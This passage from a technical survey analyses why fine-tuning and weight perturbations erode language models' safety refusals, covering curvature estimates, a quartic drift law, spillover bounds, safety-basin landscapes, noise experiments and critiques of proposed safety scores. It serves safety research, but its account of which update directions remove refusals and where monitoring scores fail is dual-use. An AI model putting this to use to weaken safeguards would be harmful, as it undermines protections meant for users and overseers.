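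The estimate fails for the larger step because the curvature changes along the step. It is low at the start, where the model is almost certain to refuse, and rises to 0.25 as the probability of refusal falls to one half. Low curvature on refusals is therefore weak evidence that they are robust. Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the largest curvatures by roughly two orders of magnitude in most layers. Yet 100 harmless examples could break these models' refusals.

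### A billion weights and ten sensitive directions

$F$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j \ge 0$, and the estimate splits into a sum over directions:

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta = \tfrac12 \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j^\top \Delta)^2 .$$

The sensitive directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which this literature calls curvatures. For example, suppose a model has $10^9$ weights, ten directions with curvature 100, and zero curvature in all others. If an update of norm 1 points in a random direction, its squared component along any one eigenvector averages $10^{-9}$, so the expected divergence is $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^{-9} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ nats. If an update of the same norm has a component of 0.1 along one sensitive direction and none along the other nine, the divergence is $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times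 0.1^2 = 0.5$ nats, a million times as much, even though that component makes up 1% of the update's squared length. An update in a random direction would need a norm of 1,000 to produce the same expected divergence.

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so these figures limit how much behavior can change. If the estimates were exact, the random update could change the average probability of compliance by at most 0.0005, and the other update by at most 0.5. The ratios that Shiromani measured between real and random updates are smaller than the ratio of one million in this example, but they also show that real updates align with sensitive directions far more than expected by chance.

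*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) uses the same formula to define a region of acceptable updates. If the developer will tolerate a divergence of $\epsilon$, the acceptable updates fill an ellipsoid that extends a distance $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_j}$ along eigenvector $v_j$. With a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the ellipsoid extends 0.1 along each direction of curvature 100 and without limit along directions of zero curvature. In a real model, unlimited movement isn't acceptable in any direction that the outputs depend on, so the ellipsoid can't serve as a certified region.

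Batra and colleagues nevertheless report that the formula predicted degradation well, with an $R^2$ of 0.991 between predicted and actual values across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B. They also derive a quadratic law for repeated updates, which matters to anyone who releases many small ones. Ten updates that each move the weights 0.01 along the same direction of curvature 100 cause 0.005 nats of degradation each when measured separately. Together they move the weights 0.1 and cause 0.5 nats of degradation, ten times the sum of the separate measurements.

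### Estimating the matrix

A developer can evaluate the formula for one known update without computing the whole matrix $F$. Since $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ is the average of $(s^\top\Delta)^2$, the developer can sample answers from the original model, compute the gradient $s$ of each answer's log-probability, and average the squared dot products of these gradients with the update. Finding the sensitive directions is harder, because $F$ has $10^{18}$ entries for a model with $10^9$ weights.

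Researchers therefore take shortcuts, such as computing the gradients on reference answers from a dataset instead of answers sampled from the model. *SafeAnchor* (2026) uses the resulting "empirical" Fisher matrix to find safety-relevant directions among LoRA weights, and acknowledges that it is a biased approximation of the true one. The paper reports that the matrix's eigenvalues decay sharply.

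Sharp decay in the eigenvalues is partly an artifact of small samples, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Comparing two behaviors measured the same way is more informative. Guo and colleagues used 100 safety prompts with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. The top direction in each module accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for safety and 27.1% for science, and the top five accounted for 65.7% and 51.6%, respectively. Some of that gap may arise because refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do.

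Even if refusals are sensitive mostly to a few directions, those directions may also matter for everything else the model does. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* looks for safety-relevant subspaces in the weights of fine-tuned models and concludes that they are not distinct. A developer who could list the sensitive directions might therefore find that customers' updates need them.

Another shortcut is to treat each weight matrix separately and ignore interactions between them, but this can overestimate or underestimate $\Delta^\top F\Delta$. Suppose two modules have one weight each, each weight has curvature 1 on its own, and the interaction term is −1. Raising both weights by 1 gives $\Delta^\top F\Delta = 0$ because the effects cancel, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 gives 4. The module-by-module sum is 2 in both cases.

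Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested the shortcut on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. They found that ignoring interactions between blocks can produce errors as large as the quantity being estimated, even in mid-sized language models. To avoid these errors, they multiplied the full Hessian by vectors, which takes about two ordinary gradient computations per vector, and used the products to study the spectra of open models with up to 100 billion parameters.

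### How far the approximation reaches

Batra and colleagues' result concerns finished updates, whereas Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how long a quadratic approximation can stand in for the real network during training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, they trained a 150-million-parameter language model on 3 billion tokens and saved a copy after every 10% of the run. From each copy, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, built from the derivatives at that copy. They then put the resulting weights into the real network and compared its loss with that of the original run. For next-token prediction, the curvature matrix they used equals the Fisher matrix on ordinary text.

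The approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the training budget when it started from copies saved in the first half of training. From the copy saved at 90%, it stayed that accurate for 8.4 to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest continuation Meterez and colleagues tried. This is encouraging for work on fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model. But they measured average loss on the same kind of text throughout. Fine-tuning changes the data, and a model's refusals can fail while its average loss hardly changes.

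The measured curvatures often split into a group of large values, whose number depended on vocabulary size, and a long tail that fell off as a power law. Such a tail can hold much of the total curvature. If curvatures fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over a billion directions, the top ten would hold only about 14% of the sum. For ordinary text, therefore, sensitivity isn't confined to ten directions. It may be more concentrated for refusals, but the evidence comes from samples of about 100 prompts.

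### The random-update argument and its failure

The billion-weight example supports an optimistic argument. A step of length $\eta$ in a uniformly random direction has an expected divergence of about $\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/2n$, where $n$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the curvatures. When a few directions hold nearly all the curvature and $n$ is in the billions, this divergence is tiny. There is no evident reason for fine-tuning on recipes or school mathematics to move the weights in the directions that affect refusals, so on this argument it should nearly always leave refusals almost unchanged.

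Refusals fail after harmless training far more often than the random-update argument predicts. The theory behind the *alignment instability condition*, proposed in 2026, uses that argument as a null model and identifies two faulty assumptions. Training gradients are highly structured, so a fine-tuning update does not resemble a random vector. The Fisher matrix also changes as the weights move, so directions that were harmless at the start can become sensitive.

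The condition has three parts. Here $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, $H$ is the Hessian of that loss, and $P$ is the projection onto the sensitive directions of the safety behavior.

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions each have at least a certain curvature, and the curvatures of all other directions add up to almost nothing.
- Initial orthogonality: $\|Pg\|$ is close to zero, so the first training step barely touches the sensitive directions.
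- Curvature coupling: $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \kappa$ for some $\kappa > 0$.

If initial orthogonality fails, the update moves along the sensitive directions from the first step. The distance it moves is proportional to training time, so the divergence grows with the square of that time. Training on harmful answers plausibly works this way.

### How the path bends

Coupling matters because of how gradient descent moves. In the idealized version with infinitely small steps, the weights move with velocity $-g$. As they move, the gradient itself changes at a rate $-Hg$, so the path accelerates by $Hg$:

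$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \tfrac12 t^2 Hg .$$

The first term misses the sensitive directions when initial orthogonality holds, but the second one may not.

Training can move weights in a sensitive direction even if the first gradient has no component along it. Consider the loss $L(a, b) = -a - 0.1\,ab$, with both weights starting at zero, where $a$ matters only to the new task and the model's refusals are sensitive to $b$. The initial gradient points entirely along $a$, so a developer who checked only the first training step would see no threat to refusals. But as $a$ grows, the term $-0.1\,ab$ produces a gradient along $b$, and training raises $b$ too. After time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $0.05\,t^2$. If the divergence in refusal behavior has curvature 100 along $b$ and zero along $a$, it is about $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times (0.05\,t^2)^2 = 0.125\,t^4$, which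 is 0.008 nats at $t = 0.5$, 0.125 at $t = 1$ and 2 at $t = 2$.

For the general case, the theory gives a lower bound on the movement along the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature:

$$\|F^{1/2}P\,(\theta(t) - \theta(0))\| \ \ge\ \tfrac12\kappa t^2 - e\,t - O(t^3),$$

where $e$ is the initial overlap in the same weighted units. Once the first term dominates, squaring it and halving the result gives a divergence of about $\kappa^2 t^4/8$. In the example, $\kappa = \sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$, which gives $0.125\,t^4$ again. The proponents offer this quartic law as the reason refusals seem to collapse suddenly. Doubling the training time multiplies the divergence by 16, so a job that looks harmless at 100 steps may not be at 300.

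### What the quartic law requires

The bound applies only to early training, but not to its very start. Its right-hand side is positive only when $t > 2e/\kappa$, because until then the initial overlap can cancel the bend. For instance, adding $0.01\,b$ to the example loss makes $e = 0.1$. The weight $b$ then decreases at first and returns to zero at $t = 0.2$, which is exactly $2e/\kappa$. The bound also requires $t$ to be small enough for the cubic term to be negligible. The condition does not guarantee that some $t$ meets both requirements.

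The proof also has a gap. It combines the bound on movement with a quadratic approximation of the safety loss, which has an error of order $t^3$. For small $t$, this error is larger than the $t^4$ term, so the quartic bound doesn't follow without a further assumption. When the harmless directions have exactly zero curvature and the initial overlap is exactly zero, the cubic error vanishes, but a second term of order $t^4$ remains, which can add to the effect of the bend or cancel it. One would then normally expect fourth-power growth, though with a different constant from the theorem's.

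The theory also assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned, meaning that its answers follow the ideal distribution exactly. The KL divergence from the original model begins with a quadratic term for any starting model, but the theory needs this assumption to count every divergence as a loss of safety. A real aligned model still answers some harmful requests, and an update may make it safer by moving it toward refusing them. An alternative version of the theory drops the assumption and instead assumes the quadratic lower bound on safety loss directly.

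The main theorem also assumes that the sensitive directions stay fixed, as the null model does. An extension allows them to rotate if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. The variable $t$ is time under idealized gradient descent, which corresponds only loosely to steps of Adam, the optimizer that most fine-tuning jobs use.

### Testing the overlap score

The proponents tested a simpler prediction, that updates do more harm when they overlap more with the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Three datasets were benign: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A fourth contained 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Two contained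 bad advice and came from work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training changes behavior broadly. The seventh paired 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded each model's answers to 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
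| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The *overlap score* is $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, computed one module at a time and averaged over each transformer block. To make this computation feasible, the researchers used random projection to compress each module's weight change to 4,096 numbers and estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers in the BeaverTails dataset.

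Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the harmful answers and both kinds of bad advice from the three benign datasets. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples, even though they raised the harmfulness grade about as much as the bad advice did. The researchers suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of topics in Alpaca may be the cause. Projection noise is a plausible explanation because, with 4,096 numbers, the random error in an update's estimated component along a given direction is about 1.6% of the update's length, enough to hide a small component that matters.

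The table also shows that school mathematics, one of the datasets with low overlap, raised Qwen's grade from 1.24 to 3.42, almost as high as bad medical advice did. The overlap score therefore tracked the category of the data better than the harm the data caused, and a developer who relied on the score would have passed the mathematics model.

Under LoRA, the score did not reliably track harmfulness. One proposed reason is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which the original Fisher matrix describes poorly. This is a serious limitation because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. The LoRA results are also evidence against the claim that safety loss is inevitable, because LLaMA's harmfulness grade did not rise after training on dialogue summaries or mathematics.

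The experiment also did not test the quartic law. The researchers did not track divergence over training time, and they thought the second-order calculation needed to measure the coupling would take too much compute. Computing the score requires the finished weight update, so a developer must train the model first and could then run the 520 prompts instead.

### Spillover from a local edit

A different theorem gives a lower bound without requiring the path to bend. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues ask when fitting a few new examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere. They call this change *spillover* and define it as half the average squared change in output over a chosen evaluation population, such as the prompts where a developer wants no change.

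The argument is complete in the linear case, where $f_\theta(x) = \theta^\top x$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs of the $m$ fine-tuning examples, and let $r$ be the vector of output changes that the new labels require. An update $\Delta$ fits the examples if $X\Delta = r$. Gradient descent adds up multiples of the example inputs, so $\Delta$ stays in their span, and gradient descent reaches the shortest update that fits.

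If $\sigma$ is the spectral norm of $X$, the update must have length at least $\|r\|/\sigma$, because $X$ cannot stretch a shorter vector to length $\|r\|$. Spillover equals $\tfrac12\Delta^\top K\Delta$, where $K$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the evaluation population. For squared loss, $K$ plays the part that the Fisher matrix plays for KL divergence. Let $\gamma_{\text{ov}}^2$ be the smallest value of $v^\top K v$ over all unit vectors $v$ in the space spanned by the fine-tuning inputs. Then

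$$\text{spillover} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\gamma_{\text{ov}}^2\,\|\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{ov}}\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

The quantity $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$, the *tangent-space overlap*, is large when every direction in which training on the new examples can move the weights also affects outputs on the evaluation population. In a nonlinear model, gradients of the output with respect to the weights replace the raw inputs.

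The size of the bound depends on how much structure the two populations share. For Gaussian inputs and few examples, Awasthi and colleagues show that spillover is at least a constant times $\|r\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)^2$, where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariances of the fine-tuning and evaluation inputs. If both populations have total variance 1, spread evenly over the same 80 dimensions, the ratio of traces is 1/80. If the variance is spread evenly over the same six dimensions instead, the ratio is 1/6, and if the populations share no dimensions, it is zero. Having many weights therefore helps isolate an edit only if the inputs vary along the additional dimensions.

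### From linear models to networks

The theorem extends the result to any smooth model that gradient descent fits to a few examples without moving far from its starting weights. The required edit must be small compared with quantities that describe how quickly the model's gradients change. Under those conditions, spillover is at least a constant times $(\gamma_{\text{ov}}\|r\|/\sigma)^2$, as in the linear case.

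The proof has four steps. Fitting the new labels forces the weights to move at least a certain distance. Because the gradients barely change over that distance, nearly all the movement stays in the space spanned by the initial gradients. Because of overlap, movement in that space changes outputs on the evaluation population, and the smoothness assumption ensures that nonlinear effects are too small to undo those changes. Theorists usually use the fact that weights stay close to their starting point to prove that training succeeds, but this proof uses it to show that fitting the new labels must change outputs on the evaluation population.

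Awasthi and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with linear models, two-layer networks and a small model with one attention layer. Inputs came from two populations, each lying near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the two shared. They trained each model on both populations, changed the labels of a few examples from one population, fine-tuned on those examples and measured spillover, which is how much the outputs changed on the other population. With 32 examples, spillover rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.156 with all six shared in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.149 in the attention model.

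In another test, the fine-tuning and evaluation inputs had the same center, but the evaluation inputs were spread more widely and so lay farther from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover increased with that distance. This is unsurprising for a linear model, since larger inputs magnify any change in the weights, but it shows that an edit can also affect inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples.

### Why a penalty on movement may not help

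Many fine-tuning methods penalize distance from the original weights. In the attention model, Awasthi and colleagues found that such a penalty greatly reduced total weight movement, but spillover was still large when overlap was high.

A linear example with one edit shows why. Suppose the input is $(2, 0.5)$, the new label requires the output to rise by 1, and the evaluation inputs vary only in the first coordinate, with an average square of 1. The shortest update that fits the new label is about $(0.47, 0.12)$, with length 0.49 and spillover 0.11. Adding half the squared length of the update to the usual half squared error shrinks the update by 19%, so the output rises by only 0.81 and spillover falls to 0.073. The penalty shrinks the update without changing its direction, so the ratio of spillover to the squared rise in output stays the same.

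The update $(0, 2)$, by contrast, makes the full edit with no spillover, but it is four times as long as the shortest update. A developer who ranked the two by weight distance would therefore choose the worse one.

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* describes a similar pattern in the loss of broad capabilities. Updates of about the same length can have very different effects. Many methods meant to stabilize fine-tuning slow the model's movement along a given tradeoff curve between what it gains on the task and the broad capabilities it loses, but don't move it to a better curve.

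### Limits of the spillover theorem

The theorem covers squared loss, but language models train on cross-entropy. Its conditions also restrict it to few examples. Even where it applies, the bound weakens as data grow, because $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$ is a minimum over all directions in the fine-tuning space. Each new example adds directions, which can lower the minimum but never raise it. If one of two examples strongly affects the evaluation population and the other does not affect it, the overlap and the bound are both zero, even though editing the first example still causes spillover.

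The largest gap in the evidence is that the experiments used small models. Their attention model has vectors of 80 numbers, and Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the explanation for language models needs more detailed experiments. Nobody has yet shown that harmless fine-tuning data and harmful prompts overlap enough in a full-size model for the theorem to guarantee a noticeable change. Spillover also counts any change in output, even one that doesn't affect whether the model refuses. A model that refuses a prompt by a wide margin can still refuse it after a moderate change in token scores.

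### Bounds from above and from below

To skip a re-test, a developer needs an upper bound on drift. The quadratic form is an estimate that can err in either direction, and in the one-weight example it was less than half the true divergence. It would become an upper bound with the help of a number $C$ that caps the third derivative of the KL divergence, in every direction, everywhere between the old weights and the new:

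$$D \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta + \tfrac{C}{6}\,\|\Delta\|^3 .$$

But $C$ is a worst-case constant over a region, and bounding it through dozens of layers is hard for the same reason that bounding a Lipschitz constant is. Without a bound on $C$, the ellipsoid of Batra and colleagues limits drift only to second order. The random-update calculation also gives an upper bound on drift to second order, with high probability, but only for random updates, which training does not produce.

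The quartic law and the spillover theorem give lower bounds on drift. If a developer verifies the conditions of either result and gets a large bound, they can conclude that behavior has changed and that a new test is necessary. A bound near zero would not justify skipping the test, because the drift could still be large.

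## Experiments with random and chosen perturbations

Derivatives at the original weights predict drift only over short distances in weight space. To study larger changes, researchers can alter the weights, run the altered model and measure its behavior. These experiments need no approximation, but each one tests a single point in weight space, so the results depend heavily on which points the researchers choose.

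### Drawing a safety landscape

The usual choice is a random direction. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution for every weight, which gives a direction $d$. They then rescale the part of $d$ that belongs to each layer $i$, so that its norm equals the norm of that layer's weights:

$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\| .$$

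Finally, they move the weights along the direction in 20 steps, run the model with weights $\theta + \alpha \hat d$ at each step, and plot the compliance rate against $\alpha$. Because of the rescaling, $\alpha$ is the relative size of the change in every layer. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a layer of norm 100 moves by 10 and a layer of norm 1 moves by 0.1. With two random directions, the plot is a surface instead of a curve.

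To measure compliance, Peng and colleagues used 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of common refusals. The rule is fast but crude. It counts gibberish as compliance, and it recorded a refusal when the base version of Llama-2 repeated the safety instructions placed before the conversation.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues drew landscapes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. All four models kept their original compliance rate throughout a neighborhood of the original weights, and at its edge the rate rose abruptly, almost like a step. They called the flat region the *safety basin*. The shape was the same with a different grader and a different set of harmful requests. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than for the 7-billion-parameter one.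 By contrast, scores on exam questions in algebra, history and foreign policy changed gradually.

The basin can be very wide compared with ordinary updates. At $\alpha = 0.25$ along one random direction, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused a sample harmful request, although the weights had moved further than the 15 to 16% that Shiromani measured for supervised fine-tuning. But at $\alpha = -0.25$, it answered the request in fluent English. Past about 0.4 in either direction, the model lost its fluency, so some of the compliance recorded there is probably gibberish.

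They also moved the weights in a straight line from the base Llama-2-7B to the chat model. Compliance was much lower at the chat end and stayed low around it. They were surprised that it stayed low, because a few harmful training examples can undo refusals, which had suggested that an aligned model might sit on a sharp point in weight space.

However, Peng and colleagues found the flat region using plain harmful requests. They also tested Llama-2 on six published jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers had written to get around its refusals. Four worked on the original weights, but some slightly perturbed copies resisted far more of the six than the original did. Six prompts are very few, but the result makes sense because a small change to the weights can easily break a prompt that an attacker optimized until it just succeeded on one set of weights.

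### A score for the basin

Peng and colleagues summarize the landscape in a score called VISAGE. With $S(\alpha)$ as the compliance rate in percent,

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_\alpha\bigl[100 - S(\alpha)\bigr], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform on } (-0.5,\, 0.5), \quad S(\alpha) < 100 ,$$

averaged over three random directions. The last condition drops every point at which the model complies with everything, so the score mostly measures the basin's depth. Consider two models that refuse everything inside the basin and nothing outside it. If one basin ends at $\alpha = 0.1$ and the other at 0.4, both models score 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave a separate measure of width to future work.

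They also claim that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. The evidence is a comparison of two models. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3, and Llama-2 was safer after training on the same harmful examples. But the differences in safety were small. After ten examples, the compliance rates were 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna, and after 100 they were 95.4% and 96.7%. A score unrelated to safety would rank two models correctly half the time. The paper also gives a second value for Vicuna, 77.4, which differs from the first by about a third of the gap between the models.

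The score depends on the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) as well as the weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one.

A larger problem, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge, is that random directions don't show where training goes. A training path lies in a space of very few dimensions, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to it. To plot harmful fine-tuning, they had to use the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Along that line, each pass over the data took the model further out of the basin, the set of weights where the model is safe. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept the model inside. They conclude that a fine-tuned model stays safe as long as it stays in the basin. That is true almost by definition, and it gives no way to find the basin's edge in the direction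 that a new customer's data would move the weights.

### A slope instead of a step

More recent measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct look less like a basin. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to all the weights at three levels. They graded the replies with a classifier trained for the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and by looking for refusal phrases at the start of the reply. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

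| Noise level | Perplexity | Accuracy on ability tests | Compliance, HarmBench classifier | Compliance, Llama Guard 3 | Compliance, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

Compliance rises with noise from the first level onward, while general ability declines. At the highest level, compliance is up by 15 points when graded by counting refusal phrases but by only 6 when graded by the HarmBench classifier, perhaps because a damaged model often stops refusing without producing a usable harmful answer.

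The two experiments differ in several ways, so this result doesn't refute the basin. Peng and colleagues ran Llama-3 with Llama-2's safety-minded system prompt, and before any noise was added the model complied with 0.4% of AdvBench requests. Liu and colleagues used different requests and started from a model that already complied with about a tenth of them. They also added noise of the same absolute size everywhere, which disturbs layers with small weights the most. Still, a model with some borderline refusals can lose them well before it loses the rest.

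### Directions that someone chose

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the basin's width in two directions that come from training. The alignment direction is the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base. The harmful direction is the weight update from fine-tuning on harmful examples. They found that Llama-2-7B stayed safe over a long distance along the alignment direction but became unsafe after a short step along the harmful one. They call this shape a narrow safety basin and built a training method on it.

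Their explanation is weaker than their observation. They argue that moving at right angles to the alignment direction endangers safety, and report an average cosine of 0.0006 between the harmful and alignment directions, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But two unrelated vectors with seven billion entries typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so nearly every direction is at right angles to the alignment direction. That includes the random directions Peng and colleagues tried, and the model stayed safe over a long distance along those. Something more specific must therefore make the harmful direction dangerous. The random figure of 0.0085 is also a doubtful baseline, because it is hundreds of times larger than independent noise on all the weights would give.

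An optimizer can find even worse directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the *most-case* landscape, along random directions, with the *worst-case* landscape, along the direction that raises the loss most. The researchers searched for this worst direction using gradient steps, rescaling it after each step to match the length of the random noise. The models had wide, flat basins along random directions, but along the direction the search found, the landscape looked like a cliff for every model and every capability tested.

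The cliff is a lower bound on how bad the worst direction is, since the search may have missed a steeper one. It also describes general breakdown, which a developer would notice at once. An update that removes only refusals is harder to spot. Liu and colleagues cite others who deliberately weakened refusals by intervening on the model itself.

Random and chosen perturbations differ in effect partly because random noise is spread across many directions. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with Frobenius norm 1 to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The spectral norm of the noise is about $2/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.03$, so the noise changes the layer's output by at most about 0.03 times the length of the input vector. A rank-one update with the same Frobenius norm has spectral norm 1, so it can change the output about 32 times as much if the input aligns with the update's input direction.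 Training on similar examples tends to produce updates that align with the layer inputs from those examples.

### Neural thickets

Noise that leaves refusals alone can still change other behavior. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They then measured how often the noise improved a task score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

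$$\delta(m) = \Pr\bigl[\,s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\bigr].$$

The share of randomly perturbed models that scored higher than the original rose with model size. Noise that flipped a few answers at random would improve the score almost half the time, so small gains are weak evidence of real improvement. But the trend also held for gains of five percentage points. Gan and Isola call a neighborhood full of such improved models a *thicket*.

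The improved models were mostly specialists. Across 500 perturbations and seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, noise that improved performance on one task tended to reduce it on others, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. A developer who checked only the average score over all seven tasks could miss large gains on some and large losses on others.

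To find out where thickets come from, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, adding random noise to its weights produced many different continuations, some better than the original. Noise had almost no effect on the shape of an untrained network's output, and a network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect at continuing them without noise. Varied training data seems to matter more for producing thickets than the details of language models.

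A training method based on this effect tries up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, keeps the 50 that score best on a small sample of the task, and has them vote on each answer. It matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most tests, but some of the improvement was superficial. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 86.7% on school mathematics with this method, but 19.0 points of its gain came from problems the base model had already solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems the base model had gotten wrong.

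### Do the gains need new weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced these gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026) and offered a simpler explanation. They left the model's weights unchanged and added a random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary. Each copy of the model used the same numbers for every question and position, so it always slightly favored the same tokens. Choosing the best 50 copies and having them vote on answers raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights instead, with the same number of tries, raised it to 74.7%.

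The advantage over weight noise mostly disappeared in a larger comparison. With 5,000 tries each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three. Sampling several answers from the unmodified model and voting reached 77.7% on the same mathematics problems. Most of the gain for strong models therefore seems to come from varying the answers and voting on them. Weaker models also needed the selection step, because most of their varied answers were wrong.

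Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the original weights. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, and the thickets were densest in larger models.

Their analysis of the mechanism matters more for behavioral drift. To first order, noise $\sigma\varepsilon$ in the weights changes the token scores by $\sigma J\varepsilon$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. They checked how many of the changes in top token this linear formula reproduced on arithmetic puzzles:

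| Noise per weight | Changes in top token reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

Local theory works well for random noise at the scale of the thicket experiments and fails at a few times that scale. It also suggests how a safety basin and a thicket can surround the same weights. If small noise mostly shifts token scores, it first changes the choices where the top two scores are close. A long calculation has many such choices, and one different step can change the answer. A well-trained refusal to a plain harmful request may have a wide margin between those scores at the start and survive much larger shifts. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring the margins of refusals and calculations in the same noisy models.

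### How wide is the region for one behavior?

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (November 2026) trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal state at every position, leaving the weights unchanged. On average, this matched LoRA's accuracy across 17 tasks and 18 models. They then measured the region around nine trained behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona, by stretching, shrinking or rotating the vectors and checking how much of each behavior survived.

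The vector kept at least 90% of its effect when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, or when rotated by up to 34 degrees. It kept at least half when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times that length, or when rotated by up to 50 degrees. A rotation of 34 degrees leaves 83% of the vector's length along its original direction, and a rotation of 50 degrees leaves 64%. These values are close to the shortest lengths that kept 90% and 50% of the effect, so rotation seems to reduce the effect mainly by shortening the component along the original direction, while the sideways component does little.

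The sideways part did matter when it pointed toward another trained behavior. For four personality and style traits, the 90% limit fell from 34 degrees in ordinary directions to 13 degrees toward another trained behavior. At 13 degrees, the vector still has 97% of its length along the original direction.

Gröger and colleagues also related these widths to the thickets. For each behavior, they tried 300 random weight perturbations, kept the 20 best and checked whether any still helped on new prompts. In the eight models where the search ever succeeded, it found an improved copy for 17% of the behaviors in the widest quarter of regions and none in the narrowest quarter. So wide regions are easier to hit by chance, though the search still usually missed them. The nine behaviors did not include refusal. The widths were measured for vectors in the internal state, so they don't give a safe distance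 for weight changes.

### Noise on a few chosen weights

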